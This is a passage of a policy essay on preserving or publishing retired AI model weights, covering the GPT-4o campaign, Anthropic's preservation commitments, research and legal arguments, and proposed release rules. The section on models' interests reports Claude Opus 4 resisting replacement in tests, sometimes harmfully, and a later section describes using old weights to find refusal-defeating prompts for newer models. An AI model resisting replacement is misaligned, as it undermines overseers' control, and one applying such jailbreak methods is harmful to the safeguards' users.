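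No frontier developer appears to have announced a deposit of old weights with an outside custodian, such as a national library. A copy held there would survive the developer's bankruptcy or a change of management. The foundation in Trolltech's Qt agreement had a similar role. But a custodian would have to guard the weights as well as the developer does, because every extra copy gives thieves another target.

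### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* calls this a small, low-cost step that would let the company bring old models back. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that the promise went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. He also wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models, but didn't think publishing the weights was a viable one.

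Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights lasts only as long as the company does. That makes for a poor archive, because if Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors might decide what happened to the weights.

Anthropic also committed to interviewing each model before retiring it, and to keeping the transcript with a report on how people had used the model. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement, but asked for a standard interview process and more help for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic wrote a standard protocol and published a support page, but it doesn't promise to act on what models ask for.

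*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying subscribers, and through the API to people who apply. When an interviewer asked about its preferences, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, and Anthropic suggested a blog. The model was to write an essay a week for at least three months. Anthropic's staff would review the essays and post them unedited, though they could veto any of them.

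The gesture drew some mockery, including a report from The Decoder headlined *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Continued access to Opus 3 matters more than the blog, because it shows that a developer can retire a model from its main service and still let interested people use it. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because users and researchers found it unusually interesting, and didn't promise to do the same for other models. By December 2026 it had retired seven more. It still hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but this could mean hosted access, and Anthropic hasn't said it would publish any weights.

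### The campaign for GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5. In a public question session, one user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working on it, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

The second removal was permanent. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now had more of the warmth people liked in it. The petition *Save GPT-4o* disputes the first reason, arguing that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. If so, the 0.1% counts only people who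 switched back, and some who preferred GPT-4o won't have bothered.

ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (October 2026) follows the campaign from there. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco on 28 February, with several hundred paper cranes. Over the following months the campaigners asked for less and less:

- The February petition asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights and architecture under a licence for non-commercial research. A press release from the #keep4o community asked for text-only weights, without the parts that handle sound and images.
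- In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under a permissive licence. Failing that, it wanted a public promise not to delete them.
- In October a campaigner proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models. OpenAI would publish the finished weights but no training data, methods or internal tools, much as a restaurant might serve a dish without giving out the recipe.

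OpenAI hadn't replied to any of this by 11 October, ITHome reports. The company also hadn't mentioned the weights when it announced the retirement. In a forum post titled *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer asked OpenAI's policy team only whether the company keeps or deletes the weights of retired models. OpenAI could answer that without revealing anything valuable.

The campaign is better evidence of demand for the service than for the weights. By October, 23,930 people had signed an older petition to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT, while the February petition for the weights had 472 signatures. The older petition had ten more months to collect names, but that can't explain a fiftyfold difference.

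OpenAI planned to shut down the earliest API version, from May 2024, on 23 October. TecAdmin's calendar lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the remaining versions, except for some speech versions.

### Research

Scientists lose the most from private preservation, because a model stored privately is as useless to them as a deleted one. For example, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reran the WeirdML benchmark on every major historical model still available, going back to GPT-4 in June 2023. Each retirement leaves fewer models for the next study of this kind.

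Hosted access on request, like the arrangement for Opus 3, is enough for scientists who only need to send prompts and read the answers. Anyone studying a model's internal workings needs the weights or special tools for looking inside it. Anthropic or OpenAI could provide those to approved researchers without publishing the weights.

If a company only preserves a retired model, researchers need its permission to study it. The company may be tempted to refuse a researcher who wants to show that the model harmed people. Publishing the weights removes that veto and lets people confirm that they are all testing the same file.

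The March 2025 version of GPT-4o that the coalition asked for wouldn't suit every study. Someone investigating how chatbots encourage self-harm would want the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew a month later. Even with the right version, an archive of only the weights wouldn't fully recreate what people used, because ChatGPT added hidden instructions, stored memories of earlier chats and, from September 2025, passed some emotional conversations to a different model.

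### The historical record

The developer who wrote to OpenAI made the historical argument most clearly. For much of 2025, GPT-4o was the main way the public encountered AI. A historian in 2060 who wants to know what those conversations were like will have screenshots and complaints, but would learn more by talking to the model.

A future historian doesn't need the weights in 2027, so private preservation is enough for now. The greater danger is that the company deletes the weights or closes before anyone thinks they are harmless enough to release. Depositing them with a library would help prevent that loss, even if nobody could open them for thirty years.

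Old weights may also be evidence. By the time GPT-4o left ChatGPT, OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). An expert witness could test how the original model responds to someone in distress only if OpenAI had kept the weights.

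### Attachment and dependence

According to ITHome, a study of nearly 1,500 posts by people who wanted to keep GPT-4o found that some had come to rely on it as a companion and others as a tool they had built their days around. Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, treats the model as assistive technology for neurodivergent users and urges people to file complaints under American disability law. Autistic users in particular had used it to sort out their feelings and work out how to express them.

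These users have a stake in publication because OpenAI could withdraw a hosted model at two weeks' notice but couldn't take back a download. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some were already making their own substitutes, which may copy the model's tone but are still different models.

The lawsuits over GPT-4o are a reason not to publish it. The courts may reject the claims, but if the claims are even partly right, the model was most dangerous to the people most attached to it. On its own servers, OpenAI could reverse a bad update, send a conversation about suicide to a more careful model, and try to identify users who were children, but it could do none of this for a downloaded copy.

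The coalition argued for publication on the grounds that OpenAI's 2024 safety report had rated GPT-4o low-risk for hacking, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings are a good answer to fears about terrorism, but they don't cover emotional dependence. Comparing GPT-4o with today's open models doesn't settle the matter either, because even a much more capable model is no substitute to someone who wants GPT-4o in particular. Publication could therefore add to the harm even though GPT-4o is long out of date.

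Most of the campaigners probably couldn't run GPT-4o themselves. *Open Source GPT-4o* estimates that the model has 200 to 500 billion weights, so running it would take a large server. These campaigners would depend on whichever company chose to host it, and the least careful host might attract the most vulnerable users. For people who miss the model, continued hosting with safeguards seems better than publication. Most of the petitioners also asked for continued hosting, and subscribers could pay for it.

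Developers can reduce the problem earlier. Anthropic advises users who grow attached to a model to bear in mind that the company has historically deprecated most models about a year after release. A company that sells a friendly chatbot could tell users on the first day how long its models usually remain available.

### The models' own interests

Anthropic gives two further reasons for keeping old weights, and the more practical one is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when it had none, it sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour. A model that believes its developer will keep its weights may have less reason to resist replacement. Anthropic doesn't report testing whether its promise to keep them has this effect.

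The other reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Nobody knows whether they do. Keeping the weights is a cheap precaution, because a company that later concluded it had harmed a model could still do something about it.

In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) thinks this is not enough. The unfinished essay, written for the research group Anima Labs but not reviewed by its founders, presents evidence that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement. Newer models are much less averse. Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer, and that the damage could affect the alignment of future models.

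A simpler explanation for the change is that newer models may be calmer because of their training. Anthropic says that part of its response to shutdown-avoiding behaviour is to train models to view such situations more positively. Calmness produced this way wouldn't show whether the models have interests or what those are. The retirement interviews have a similar weakness because, as Anthropic admits, the context can bias a model's answers. Opus 3 told its interviewers that it was at peace with its retirement but hoped its "spark" would endure in some form. It is hard to know how much weight to give either remark.

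Even if models have interests, publication might not serve them. Starlight opens with a quotation in which Opus 4 expresses distress at the thought of conversations becoming fewer and then stopping. Publication could keep the conversations going, which storage alone can't do. But it would also let strangers retrain the model into something it would have objected to, or run thousands of copies in whatever conditions they liked, and nobody could stop them. Publication would also reward the behaviour that worries safety researchers, since a model that wanted to escape its developer's control would get what it wanted. Private preservation with some continued use avoids both problems.

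### Why developers keep old weights closed

Altman once expected openness to come after a delay, predicting in a Munich talk that there would be very good open models "a few years later", once people knew the limits and how to make the models safe, The Decoder reported. In early 2025 he wrote, in a reply that Willison reproduced, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, but that changing this wasn't its highest priority. GPT-4o would have been an obvious candidate for release, but OpenAI published gpt-oss instead, which let it keep its most valuable intellectual property private, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025).

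The plainest reason to preserve a retired model without publishing it is to protect trade secrets. People can't run a model without knowing its architecture, so publishing the weights gives away the model's size, how its parts fit together and any unusual design choices. The weights don't fully reveal how the model was made, but an expert can learn a good deal about that from them. This reason weakens fairly quickly as rivals publish better designs, though it lasts longer if the developer still uses the same design in the models it sells.

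A second worry is distillation, which the Manhattan Institute says is part of the reason leading laboratories don't open even their older models. A company that distils a hosted model has to pay for its answers and avoid a ban. With the weights, it can generate as many answers as its computers allow. It can also see the probability the model gave every possible next word, which is more useful for training a copy than the chosen word alone. This worry also fades once open models are better than the retired one, because a rival would do better to learn from those, unless it wants a particular style, as some makers of companion apps might with GPT-4o.

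Memorised data is a more lasting problem. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can include copyrighted books and people's private details. A host can filter such replies and limit how often people try, but someone with the weights can search for memorised text without these restrictions. Vice mentions that OpenAI has already faced complaints and lawsuits over its use of newspapers and books. Copyright lasts for decades, a home address may stay private for as long as someone lives there, and techniques for extracting text will probably improve. Testing before release can find some memorised material, but if it misses something, a court can't order thousands of strangers to delete their copies. Developers of open models run this risk too, so it needn't rule out publication.

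Waiting reduces a developer's liability only partly. The deadline for suing over a conversation in 2025 will eventually pass, but each new injury after publication could lead to a new claim. The developer would also be releasing a model it knew people blamed for deaths, so it would find it hard to argue that it hadn't foreseen the danger. This is probably OpenAI's strongest reason not to publish GPT-4o's weights, though the company hasn't cited it.

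Finally, an old model can help attackers study a new one. Someone with the old weights can use software to test huge numbers of prompts, find some that defeat the model's refusals, and try them on the developer's current hosted model. These prompts are more likely to work if the two models share much of their training. For example, Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so a weakness in one may well exist in the other. The risk depends on how closely the models are related rather than on how many years have passed. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a closed developer's new model was built from an old one, so they have to take the company's word for when the risk has ended.

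The risk of losing sales is a strong reason for a developer not to publish a model it still sells, but that risk mostly disappears once the developer has withdrawn the model.

### Is retirement the right time to publish?

Developers retire a model when it is no longer worth hosting, but it may still be unsafe to publish. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026, about two months after the model showed a large jump in hacking ability on AISI's tests, but has not yet set a retirement date. A rule that required developers to publish every model's weights at retirement could have led to Mythos Preview's release while open-weight models were still far behind it.

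The hacking risk looks much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic expects to retire on 22 January 2027. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network seven months before that date. A worst-case fine-tuning test would still have to confirm that the weights add little, and Anthropic would have to consider how much Opus 4.5 has in common with the models it still sells.

Claude 2.1 is probably a better candidate for publication than any of these. Anthropic retired it in July 2025, open models overtook it long ago, and its design is unlikely to interest competitors. No grieving users are campaigning for it either. The main remaining obstacle would be memorised data. Scientists could use the weights to rerun studies from 2023 and 2024.

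A developer that keeps the weights can decide separately whether to publish each of these models, and can take years to do so. Before the last text versions of GPT-4o leave its API in January 2027, OpenAI could at least promise the model's users and historians that it won't delete the weights.

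## Can a release schedule be made binding?

A developer that has only announced a release schedule can postpone it, change which model it covers or drop it. By late July 2026, xAI was five months late in publishing Grok 3's weights and had faced no consequences beyond some complaints. As of December, neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that sets a date for publishing weights.

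Legislators could order developers to publish by a certain date, or forbid them to publish until they meet some condition. The ban looks easier to enforce, because an order to publish needs an exception for dangerous models, and a developer that doesn't want to publish can claim that its model is dangerous.

### Contracts, deposits and published plans

Courts rarely enforce a promise that nobody paid for. A hospital that bought servers because Musk had promised Grok 3's weights in "about 6 months" would struggle to win a case against xAI. It would have a stronger case if it had paid for a contract that named the model and the release date. A large buyer, such as a government, could insist on such a contract.

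The penalty would have to exceed what the developer gains by breaking its commitment. If keeping an old model closed for another year is worth $200 million, the developer could pay a $20 million penalty and still gain $180 million.

If the weights were deposited with a custodian at launch, the developer would no longer decide whether to release them. The custodian could publish them on the agreed day unless an independent evaluator objected. Patents work a little like this, since an inventor discloses the invention early and competitors don't need the inventor's help when the patent expires. The main drawback would be having to guard the extra copy.

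Congress could also make developers follow their own published plans. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft law, released in June, that would apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have over $500 million in annual revenue. It would require them to publish a plan for managing severe risks, and independent auditors would check every six months that they were following it. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. If the law covered a release date in such a plan, a developer that missed the date by five months could owe about $150 million.

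A promise to wait would fit into a safety plan more naturally than a promise to publish. But the developer writes the plan and could leave the schedule out.

The draft's safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the Act's backers hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December as part of a combined bill. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what the Democrats would do about AI. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

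### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer at the Manhattan Institute proposed attaching a release requirement to the antitrust protection that American developers want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Developers that claimed the protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a "predictable schedule", once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

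The protection is useful because the law is unclear. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Lawfare, a legal publication, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them by July 2026. If rivals agreed to delay publishing their weights, they could appear to be restricting supply, so a joint delay might need legal protection too.

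Developers might get antitrust relief without publishing any weights. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. If Congress passed it without conditions, developers would have much less reason to accept the Manhattan Institute's trade.

The opposite risk is that developers get no protection at all. In September, Dario Amodei asked for a waiver that would let rival laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the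 Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. Both criticisms target a broad exemption for slowing down together, and a narrower one for security might be better received.

"Open-weight versions" could mean old flagships or separate, weaker models like gpt-oss. The Manhattan Institute complains that the leading laboratories don't open even their older models, but its conditions for a release suit separate models better. Each release must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, and it must not threaten existing firms' intellectual property. The institute concedes that the range of models that meet all three conditions is narrow.

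For an old flagship, the first condition conflicts with a long delay. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic could no longer have beaten the best Chinese open model on general ability by publishing Fable 5.1. A developer can be sure of beating open rivals only if it publishes before they catch up, but the safety case for publishing late is strongest after they have caught up. Rivals take longer to catch up at hacking, so a flagship published early enough to win customers would probably also be the best hacking model anyone could download.

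A separate version trained without the dangerous material would avoid most of this conflict. *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, proposes that the United States build the world's most capable open model and remove its dangerous abilities before release. Moonshot AI did something similar when it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training, but the model kept most of its hacking score.

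A predictable release schedule wouldn't win back many companies that use Chinese open models unless the released models were also cheap. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report from November on why Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, use these models. All three said they choose on performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and the report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

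The institute's summary doesn't specify an interval. A binding version would have to specify one and define "capable". Otherwise a developer could claim the protection in January and publish a token model in December. The obvious sanction is to withdraw the protection, but that wouldn't deter a company that no longer wanted to cooperate with its rivals.

### A duty to publish a small copy

*Position*, by four researchers at the AI company Martian, proposes requiring any laboratory that deploys a frontier model to publish a much smaller "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many weights, use the same training data and a similar design, and learn from the frontier model's answers. It would come with a permissive licence and enough documentation for others to reproduce it.

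For a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, that means an analog with 14 to 140 billion weights. Meta's Muse Glimmer would qualify if size and timing were the only criteria. It has 30 billion weights, 3.7% as many as the open Muse Spark, and came out five days after Muse Spark 1.2 launched.

The purpose is to let outsiders do safety research that carries over to the flagship. In one experiment that *Position* cites, researchers found a way to suppress a planted back door in a model with half a billion weights, then transferred the fix to models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The fix cut the back door's success rate from almost 100% to less than 5%. The result is encouraging, but a flagship can be hundreds of times larger than any of these models. People who want to run or preserve the flagship itself would gain nothing.

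*Position* estimates that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, of which $70,053 pays for 5,700 hours of training on a single graphics chip. I don't think this figure is compatible with the requirement to use identical data. Large models were already learning from about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At six calculations per weight for each token, the analog would need

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ calculations.

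A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would take 500,000 hours. At the price *Position* uses, $12.29 an hour, that would cost about $6 million. A frontier developer could still afford it, but it is about 6% of the training budget *Position* assumes for a frontier model, rather than the 0.1% it claims.

For enforcement, the proposal relies on the Export Control Reform Act in the United States and the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Regulators could fine a laboratory or temporarily suspend its future releases, and suspension would probably hurt more. The scheme would be voluntary for a year, then compulsory. But American export law lets officials stop transfers, not order publication, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

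A government that orders a developer to publish its weights might have to pay compensation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government may not take without paying. The court gave less protection to data that Monsanto had submitted knowing it might be disclosed, in return for permission to sell its products. A voluntary bargain like the Manhattan Institute's therefore looks safer in court than an order to publish.

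### Forbidding early publication

The White House's review process for new models leaves out open weights. Forkast's *25 tech giants defend open weight AI* traces it to Executive Order 14409, which set a deadline of 1 August 2026. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the review is voluntary, its text is unpublished, and it tests the hacking abilities of closed "state-of-the-art" models before release.

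Open models were probably left out for two reasons. Anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, so a review of those safeguards would mean little. The administration also wants more American open models to compete with China's.

The framework gives developers the wrong incentive on timing, because one that publishes its weights on the first day avoids the review, while one that hosts the model for six months first may have to go through it. Nothing in Tech Brew's description of the framework suggests a second review when the hosted model's weights come out. In 2024, NTIA recommended that the government encourage audits of the strongest closed models, partly because those models indicate what open models will later be able to do. When a developer plans to publish the weights of a closed model, the audit should cover them too.

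In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, points out that Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got into an outside company's systems during a test. He sees no sense in holding version 1.2 to a lower standard because Meta planned to publish its weights. He answers the argument that people can remove an open model's safeguards by noting that they can sometimes remove a closed model's too. A better reply is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

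Others fear that such reviews would protect the largest companies. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and let other countries take the lead in open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a similar complaint from David Sacks, an adviser to the administration. A rule could partly answer this objection by covering only models with dangerous abilities close to the frontier, whether open or closed. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* treats how close those abilities are to the frontier as the relevant question.

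MacCarthy argues that a review needs to be backed by a ban on models that fail it. He writes that the US government could enforce a ban through Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, but would need China's cooperation to enforce it outside US jurisdiction. Such enforcement would make a banned model harder to get, but a ban works much better before publication, when the public has no copies. A period of hosted use before the weights are released gives a regulator time to test the model and a court time to stop the release.

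Anthropic suggested a procedure of this kind in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and that leaked in September. The company said the bill was meant to let the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects to the whole draft, including its limits on state laws. Still, a court hearing on whether to block a model would at least improve on what happened in June, when a private government letter led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. The Hindustan Times piece describes the present arrangement as licensing without a statute, a published standard or an appeal.

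The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Congress advanced on 1 September, aims to promote the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. Neither account mentions a duty for developers to publish weights or to wait before doing so. The bill might increase demand for American open models, but a developer could still keep all its models closed. The bill must also pass before January or be reintroduced.

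### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act doesn't exempt powerful open models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Kimi K3.1 Pro almost certainly counts, because it would exceed that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training. The open Muse Spark may also count, but it would need about 40 trillion.

Developers of smaller open models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but developers whose models pose systemic risk must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

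The EU AI Act sets no minimum delay or date for publication. A developer's duties under the act begin when it puts a model on the EU market, which includes selling hosted access, so waiting to publish the weights doesn't postpone them. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or recall a model, but such an order, like an American ban, would work much better before publication.

### What if the model fails its test?

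A duty to publish and a safety test can coexist if the duty applies only to models that pass. But a developer that would rather keep its model closed then has a reason to fail. It could leave dangerous biology in the training data, train the model more on hacking, or help the evaluators find the model's most dangerous capabilities. How well the duty works therefore depends heavily on what happens after a model fails.

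| Rule after a failed test | What the public gets | Effect on a developer that wants to stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| The duty ends | Nothing | Rewards it for failing |
| Evaluators retest every six months | The same model later, or never | Rewards it with at least six more months |
| The developer publishes a safer version instead | A weaker model, roughly on time | Lets it keep the flagship closed, but not avoid publishing |
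| The developer loses its antitrust protection | Nothing | Punishes it for failing |

The last rule could be the most dangerous, although it seems strict. It would put a company that needed the protection under more commercial pressure to pass a model that should fail, and the company would look for a lenient evaluator. *Beyond the Binary* warns against letting commercial pressure decide when a model is opened.

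Publishing a safer version seems the best of the four options, provided that the version has to pass its own test after someone has tried to retrain the missing abilities into it. Evaluators could also retest the flagship. The developer would have to publish something on schedule even if the flagship stayed closed for years. However, it would also have to train and test a second model, which customers may not want.

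The law would also have to specify what happens after an inconclusive test, like Anthropic's weapons tests of Claude Opus 4.6. If an inconclusive result counted as a failure, the duty to publish would seldom apply to the most capable models, the ones developers are least willing to publish voluntarily.
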